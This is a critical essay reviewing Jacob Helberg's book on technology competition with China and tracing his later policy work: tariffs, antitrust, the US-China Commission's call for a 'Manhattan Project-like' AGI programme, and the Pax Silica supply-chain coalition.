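Helberg opens his economic case with Jobs's answer to Obama about making iPhones at home. The story comes from a news report, quoted by Longreads, that cited another guest as the source for Jobs's words. Almost all of the 70 million iPhones Apple had sold the previous year were made overseas. The slogan also predates the book. *In the New Cold War, Deindustrialization Means Disarmament*, published in Foreign Policy in August 2020, told the same story and drew the same lesson about supply chains.

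That lesson is about coercion. Helberg told Speer that China used its hold on supply during the pandemic to decide who got ventilators, masks and hand sanitizer. Through his policy of "dual circulation", Xi Jinping wants China to make and consume its goods at home. Helberg fears a time when China no longer relies on the United States but the United States still relies on China, because only China could then threaten to stop trading. This is a good argument for moving production out of China but a weaker one for moving it to the United States, since a phone factory in Vietnam would reduce Beijing's leverage about as well as one in Ohio.

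Helberg accepts part of that. He told Eisenberg that Americans should make "the most essential things" themselves and leave important but non-essential goods to allies. West also thinks bringing everything back is not feasible. Deciding what counts as essential is difficult, since every industry that wants protection will say it qualifies.

Helberg thinks people exaggerate the common objection that robots would do the work in any factory that returned. He told Speer that nobody has fully automated clothes-making, let alone iPhone assembly, and that China has 133 million manufacturing workers. He is persuasive that factories still need people, but that makes his plan more expensive, because customers or taxpayers would have to cover the difference in pay. American wages would hardly matter if machines could assemble phones. He concedes that re-industrializing could be "really costly" and bring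 "some short-term pain". He also suggests that Chinese subsidies and stolen designs explain some of the price gap, but doesn't estimate how much.

By 2024 Helberg favoured steep tariffs on all Chinese hardware. They would cover Chinese companies as well as anything made in China, because Chinese firms set up offshoots in places like Mexico. He preferred tariffs to bans partly because many American manufacturers do not know which of their suppliers buy Chinese parts. Customs officers would have the same trouble, so a tariff on finished drones would be much easier to collect than one on the motors inside them.

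He wrongly told Speer that "as recently as 2000, the iPhone was manufactured in Elk Grove, California". Apple did not sell an iPhone until 2007. He probably meant the iMac desktop computers that Apple made at a factory in Elk Grove. The corrected example still shows that Apple was building computers in California not long ago. But Apple never mass-produced iPhones in the United States, so the jobs Obama asked about would be new there, and the old factory is weak evidence of what they would cost.

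### What Helberg asks of Silicon Valley

Helberg wants technology companies to give up what he calls "one company, two systems", in which a global firm obeys both democratic and Chinese law. If Beijing demands a user's personal information in secret and France expects the company to protect that user's privacy, the company cannot satisfy both. Helberg considers this increasingly hard to sustain, but companies can handle their Chinese customers separately. Apple has kept Chinese users' iCloud data in China since 2018 and has continued to do business there. Such an arrangement can be profitable for years, though it reduces Chinese users' privacy.

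Helberg also wants companies to work with the American government. He cites Google as a bad example. After employees protested, it decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Helberg asked Speer to imagine General Motors refusing on ethical grounds to build weapons on the eve of the Second World War. He said the company instead adopted the slogan "Victory is our business".

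General Motors is an awkward model for Google. It owned the German carmaker Opel, which supplied trucks to the German army, so on the eve of World War II it was itself one company under two systems. After the United States entered the war, the government halted civilian car production, leaving General Motors little choice. Google did have a choice in 2018, when the country was not fighting a world war, so the comparison will mainly convince readers who already agree that the gray war is a war.

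Helberg also makes an argument that doesn't depend on there being a war. Technology companies grew rich on an open internet and on intellectual property rules that the United States and its allies promoted, so they owe that system some support. This is a fair reply to companies that claim to be neutral, as Microsoft did when it called itself a "digital Switzerland". It doesn't settle which contracts they should accept, since a company could support the system and still object to one weapons programme. Helberg expects Washington to contribute too, and told NYU that government purchases can speed new technologies to market. Smith describes a Pentagon that favours its existing contractors over start-ups.

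### Breaking up Big Tech

Helberg also argues that breaking up the largest technology companies would threaten national security. Others had made that case before him. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that these companies contribute directly to military and intelligence operations and that their scale "can itself be an asset", citing the global "war cloud" the Pentagon was planning. It also called for attention to the risks of keeping the companies intact. The effect of a breakup on security would depend largely on how the government split the companies. Separating Amazon's cloud business from its retail business, for example, would leave the cloud business as large as before.

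Publishers Weekly found Helberg "less persuasive" on this than on his call for a democratic compact. Ellis and Frederick (2022) gave a fuller rebuttal in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation. They argued that Google, Apple and Amazon are entangled with the Chinese Communist Party and are not "national champions" like China's state-sponsored firms, and they expected new competitors to serve national security better. Helberg's own complaint about "one company, two systems" supports their objection, because he accuses the firms he wants to keep whole of divided loyalties. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, compared the dispute to older ones over defence contractors, in which critics warned that monopolies raise prices and stifle smaller firms.

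Helberg's remarks to NYU suggest one reply, that antitrust law already discourages big companies from pooling information. But in 2015 Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. Congress could remove that obstacle without promising not to break up the companies.

### The reviews

The review aggregator Book Marks rates the book's reception as mixed, based on three reviews. It classes the Publishers Weekly and Kirkus reviews as positive and Joseph Sternberg's review in The Wall Street Journal as a pan.

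Sternberg found the book comprehensive but "often jumbled", with "little new to offer" about the conflicts it describes. In the book's defence, Smith recommends reading it before five others on the technology wars, because it surveys their subjects and explains why democracies should compete with China at all.

Sternberg was more irritated by Helberg's "caginess" about what Google knew. Without that information, he thought, the policy advice came down to "trust us elites more". In 2024 Helberg told Eisenberg that he had defined foreign interference narrowly, as foreign governments posing as domestic news agencies, and had worked with Google's teams to trace where the sites were run from. He said most executives at first thought he was crazy. To judge whether the method worked, outsiders would still need to know how many sites were found and how many were missed. Helberg's best answer to the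 objection about trusting elites is the right to challenge the government's decisions in court, though TikTok used that right and lost.

Sternberg's third complaint was that Helberg looks only at "the foes outside the gates" and ignores how Americans wage such a war on themselves. Helberg's narrow definition is a partial answer, since a company can investigate whether a foreign government is hiding its identity without judging Americans' opinions. But the Russian campaign of 2016 relied on retweets by ordinary American users, which his definition leaves out.

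Smith, who had attended a dinner that Helberg hosted, expected the book to be too hawkish but agreed with nearly all of it. He noticed one weakness, which is that most of the early attacks in the book are Russian while its policies are aimed at China. Smith favours prioritising the most capable rival over the most aggressive one, but thinks the book doesn't always make that case. In a later answer to Eisenberg, Helberg said that Russia moved first online but China has since become by far the biggest player, and that China dominates in hardware because it is so expensive.

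The warmest reviewers barely discuss whether the book's remedies would work. Kirkus calls Helberg "entirely correct" about education and closer cooperation between government and business, but does not discuss the cost. Datta, writing two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, thought the predictions seemed "prescient" and found the book fascinating in the way a good horror film is. He praised its point about the political naivety of technologists but did not assess the proposals.

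The endorsements on Simon & Schuster's page deserve less weight because they are publicity. None of the six endorsers mentions a specific proposal. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, called the book "a must read" and later voted against the TikTok bill in March 2024. The page also quotes Publishers Weekly's praise, with an ellipsis in place of the reviewer's doubts about the antitrust argument.

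## How did the book's argument carry into Helberg's AI policy?

The book's most useful reader was Kevin McCarthy, who led the House Republicans when it came out. Helberg says McCarthy displayed it on his wall and circulated it among Republican colleagues, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. That account rests on Helberg's word, but McCarthy later appointed him to the US-China Commission, where he served from 2023 to 2024, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of him.

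In 2022 Helberg gathered about 100 investors and legislators for a dinner on Washington's Embassy Row, so that members of Congress could meet young companies hoping to sell defence technology to the government. More dinners followed, and they grew into the Hill and Valley Forum. Founders Fund, the investor Peter Thiel's venture firm, helped pay for the dinners, and Helberg's husband, Keith Rabois, was a partner there when the first was held. The forum helped draft and promote the TikTok law. That makes the forum a more effective answer to the rift between Washington and Silicon Valley than anything in the book. At its first public event, in May 2024, senators of both parties joined technology executives for sessions on subjects such as America's readiness for an "AI Pearl Harbor".

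By then Helberg was also a senior adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive. He had supported Pete Buttigieg in the 2020 Democratic primaries, but in 2024 he gave $1 million to Donald Trump's campaign. The Post's sources said that he and his associates were preparing an executive order for Trump that would dismantle President Biden's rules on AI. Helberg declined to comment. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, though it is unclear whether the reported draft had any part in that. Trump nominated Helberg to the State Department, and the Senate confirmed him in October 2025.

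AI had moved to the centre of Helberg's argument before he took office. In February 2024 he co-chaired a hearing that the US-China Commission published as *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). He called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could find a flaw in software or locate tanks in a satellite image. He repeated the book's warning about techno-blocs but said the United States should aim for technological dominance, a more ambitious goal than the book's. He argued that "parity means the West is losing" because China has four times America's population, so its economy could be four times as large if its workers became as productive as Americans.

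The arithmetic is correct, but China's output per person was then only about a sixth of America's at market exchange rates, and few countries have closed a gap that wide quickly. The new goal of dominance is also harder to meet than the defensive aims of 2021, because it requires the United States to stay ahead indefinitely. The earlier aims allowed for a rich China as long as it stayed out of other countries' networks.

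### A "Manhattan Project-like" programme

In November 2024 the US-China Commission put AGI at the top of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), recommending that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners, including Helberg, voted for the report.

The Commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders ahead of other orders. If a manufacturer of electrical transformers received a DX-rated order for a data centre, it would have to fill that order before one from a hospital. Neither proposal deals with keeping an AGI under control.

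The Commission also defined its goal inconsistently. It described AGI as AI "as good as or better than" humans in every domain, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first description but not the second, so Congress could not tell when the programme had succeeded.

Helberg gave Reuters his reasons, which Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI". He suggested faster permits for data centres as one way government could help, because a shortage of energy infrastructure was holding back the training of large models.

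Helberg was a prominent advocate of the proposal but apparently not its author. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that he had suggested the idea to his colleagues. Kuiken compared the plan to the original Manhattan Project, which he described as a set of contracts with industry. That description is incomplete, because companies such as DuPont built and ran the plants, but the Army owned them and directed the work. Under contracts of the kind Kuiken described, a private company could own an AGI that taxpayers had helped to fund.

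A freelance journalist who read the report when it came out objected that it offered no evidence for Helberg's claim about China. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages urging the United States to build it. China's best-known official plan, from 2017, aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its target of a 1-trillion-yuan industry suggests ordinary growth. The journalist recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, although it turned out to have only four.

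The 2017 plan is also weak evidence, because it predates ChatGPT by five years. The best support for Helberg comes from Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said months before the report that he was aiming for AGI. Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective in February 2025. A month earlier, DeepSeek had released a model that showed that Chinese developers were closer behind than many Americans had thought. Kuiken told Axios he had warned his colleagues to expect such surprises.

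Some Chinese companies were racing to build AGI, but Helberg's wording implied that the Chinese state was, and he produced no evidence of a state programme. Beijing's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets for how widely businesses and the public use AI. Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* that in July 2026 Helberg was still contrasting a state-led Chinese approach with America's reliance on its companies. But a government can lead the adoption of AI without making AGI its goal.

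China's ambitions also depend on computing power. Liang said in 2024 that his problem was the American embargo on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, days before Helberg launched Pax Silica, the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China. Bean, in *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, thought the decision did not fit the stakes officials had described. Selling the chips to China is hard to explain if the race is as decisive as Helberg believes.

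### Pax Silica

Helberg launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025, two months after his confirmation. Its founding text is *The Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), which the Australian Department of Industry published. The signatories agree to cooperate across the whole AI supply chain, from energy and refined minerals to chips, data centres and models. They also agree to reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect sensitive technology, but the commitments are not binding.

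The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel were the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026. The European Union joined in June, as the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August the Declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026).

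Helberg explained the plan in January at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Pax Silica* (2026). Governments would first agree on which technologies and infrastructure count as sensitive, because members don't want to discover, for example, that a foreign military owns a partner's biggest port. They would also act together against dumping (selling goods abroad at artificially low prices to ruin competitors), and might cap how much they buy from any one source. He thought the members had about 76% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity. That figure presumably includes Taiwan, which was taking part but had not signed.

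Private companies would carry out most of the projects, with governments removing obstacles and offering incentives. A typical supply chain might run from an African mine through a Korean refinery to an American customer such as Nvidia. Investors need to know that cheap Chinese metal will not bankrupt the refinery before they fund it, so Helberg wants agreements on dumping as well as construction projects.

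The US government's own contribution looks small. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, while one advanced chip factory can cost over $10 billion. In August it invited bids of up to $50 million for the "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), could not establish how much of the fund the government had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract.

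Bean doubts that companies will commit money for the five to ten years such investments take while American tariffs keep changing. Helberg told the Hudson audience that tariffs were "probably our biggest source of leverage". Both could be right, since a tariff threat that persuades a government to negotiate may also deter the investors it needs. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written after the June 2026 summit, Bean listed complaints that the coalition was unfocused and centred on the United States, but still considered it the best-placed group for the job.

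At that summit, 35 governments signed a looser document, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories support "pro-innovation regulation" and plan to cooperate on research, data centres and exports of AI technology. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica.

In August, Reuters obtained a draft letter from the State Department to all 35 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, summarizes it as a demand that countries choose between the American framework and a rival Chinese one. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," American officials wrote. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips, had joined both frameworks. Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text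 first.

The draft is much harsher than Helberg's earlier remarks. In February, the Washington think tank CSIS asked him whether members would have to choose between the coalition and China (*Fireside Discussion with Jacob Helberg*, 2026). He replied that many countries have a relationship with China, and that he hoped for a "reasonable understanding" about securing supply chains. He had told the Hudson audience that cooperation on minerals was less sensitive than cooperation on chips. By that reasoning, Kazakhstan could supply minerals to the coalition while keeping its ties to Beijing, and the coalition might lose those minerals if it forced Kazakhstan to choose.

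Most recently, on 15 November 2026, Helberg convened a smaller group: the seven original signatories, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. The ten signed a declaration in San Francisco and proposed five working groups, including ones on supply chains and technology security. At the start of December it was still unclear how they would carry out or pay for these commitments.

### AI regulation and safety

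Helberg usually describes AI regulation as a burden. He told the Hudson audience that the European Union's AI law "basically ensures that they're not going to have an AI industry", and called this the main obstacle to working with Brussels on economic security. The EU still joined Pax Silica five months later. The Declaration does not commit its signatories to deregulating AI, so the EU could sign it without giving up its law.

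Helberg accepts tight controls when he sees a threat to national security. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two advanced models made by the American company Anthropic. The department gave no specific reason, and foreign users regained access three weeks later. Helberg told Seth that the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, and had worked out a "sensible approach" to releasing the models safely.

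That is a severe form of regulation, since the government cut off customers first and explained afterwards. It is easier to reconcile with his other views if he objects mainly to rules that apply to every developer in advance, and not to government intervention against a particular danger. But a sudden ban gives companies no chance to prepare, as a published rule would.

The danger Helberg described to Seth comes from people who misuse AI. Losing control of an AGI is a different problem, which the Commission's proposal barely addresses. When Axios asked Kuiken about it, he acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. His answer doesn't address whether either government could control an AGI. A race could make control harder, because each side would have a reason to skip tests that slowed it down.

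### What Helberg kept and dropped

Pax Silica closely resembles the techno-bloc proposed in the 2021 book, and Bean presents it as the book's argument turned into policy. The main difference is who may join. The Declaration calls for "reliable partners" committed to fair market practices but does not require them to be democracies. The June statement names entrepreneurship, innovation and the rule of law as its values. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies, and Kazakhstan is not a democracy either. Helberg also told the Hudson audience that a "purity test" about past business with China would leave America short of friends.

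Helberg had already moved this way by 2024, when he defended working with Saudi Arabia. Including the Gulf states makes commercial sense because they have the energy and capital that data centres need in large quantities. An interest in secure supplies now unites the members.

Helberg is still concerned with equipment, but at a different point in the supply chain. The typical danger in the book was a Chinese company that could listen in on a phone network, while now it is a Chinese supplier that could withhold minerals or chips, as Beijing threatened to do with its export controls in 2025. He also still wants to compete in 5G and 6G, because most people reach AI through their phones.

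He also says he wants "everyone on the American stack", meaning American chips, networks and AI models. By the book's logic, this should worry America's partners. Helberg objected to Huawei because Beijing could give it orders, and in June Washington ordered an American company to cut off users in allied countries. The United States may well use such power more sparingly than China would, but a partner that relies on American AI has to trust Washington to do so.

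Helberg still wants to re-industrialize America, but his view of machines has changed. In 2021 he told Speer that people overestimated how much work robots could do. In 2026 he said that matching China "factory for factory" would be a race to the bottom, and he expects AI agents and automated ports to give America an advantage. Relying on automation is a more plausible way for a high-wage country to compete, but it weakens his earlier promise of factory jobs.

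Disinformation, the subject of the book's opening story, has almost disappeared from Helberg's AI policy. Neither the Declaration nor the June statement mentions it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had closed the department's office for countering foreign disinformation six months before Helberg arrived, so Helberg had little to work with. Russia is also less prominent. It was behind most of the book's early attacks, but it has a small role in making chips, so a policy built around supply chains can do little against it.

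Helberg has also softened his vocabulary. In 2021 he rejected the word "competition" as too mild. He now speaks of an AI race and of market share, and calls Pax Silica "an America strategy", not "a China strategy". That wording makes it easier for countries that trade with China to sign. But he returned to more urgent language when he testified to Congress about Pax Silica, telling members he had come to speak "about survival", according to New India Abroad.

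### Palantir and other interests

Helberg's critics suspect that the sense of emergency serves business interests. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight told The Intercept in March 2024 that Helberg should make clear whether he was speaking as an adviser to Palantir's chief executive or to Congress. Shana Marshall, who studies the arms industry, said that boards like the US-China Commission are designed to embed corporate interests in policy. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Post that the Hill and Valley group wanted the government to "pump a bunch of money into their products" and otherwise leave them alone.

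Helberg answered these charges when David Remnick raised Palantir in WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban*. He said that the company was not involved, that he had worked on the issue since 2020, and that TikTok had nothing to do with Palantir's business. He told the Post that such criticism was "unhealthy". He said that companies profited from making weapons in the Second World War, but that the whole country benefited more.

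The first answer is convincing about TikTok, since Palantir does not run a social media app. It would not work for the AGI programme, because Palantir sells AI software to the government and Helberg was advising its chief executive when he voted for the recommendation. The second answer is that companies would profit, but people should judge the policy by its results. That is fair, but it makes the quality of the evidence more important, and Helberg offered very little evidence on China's race to AGI.

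As a nominee, Helberg planned to keep hundreds of investments, including stakes in OpenAI and SpaceX, while admitting that this raised the risk of conflicts of interest, Shaw reported in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy* (2025). In office, he has told audiences that SpaceX shows why companies should lead, and has described Stargate, a data-centre venture involving OpenAI, as a model for partnerships between countries.
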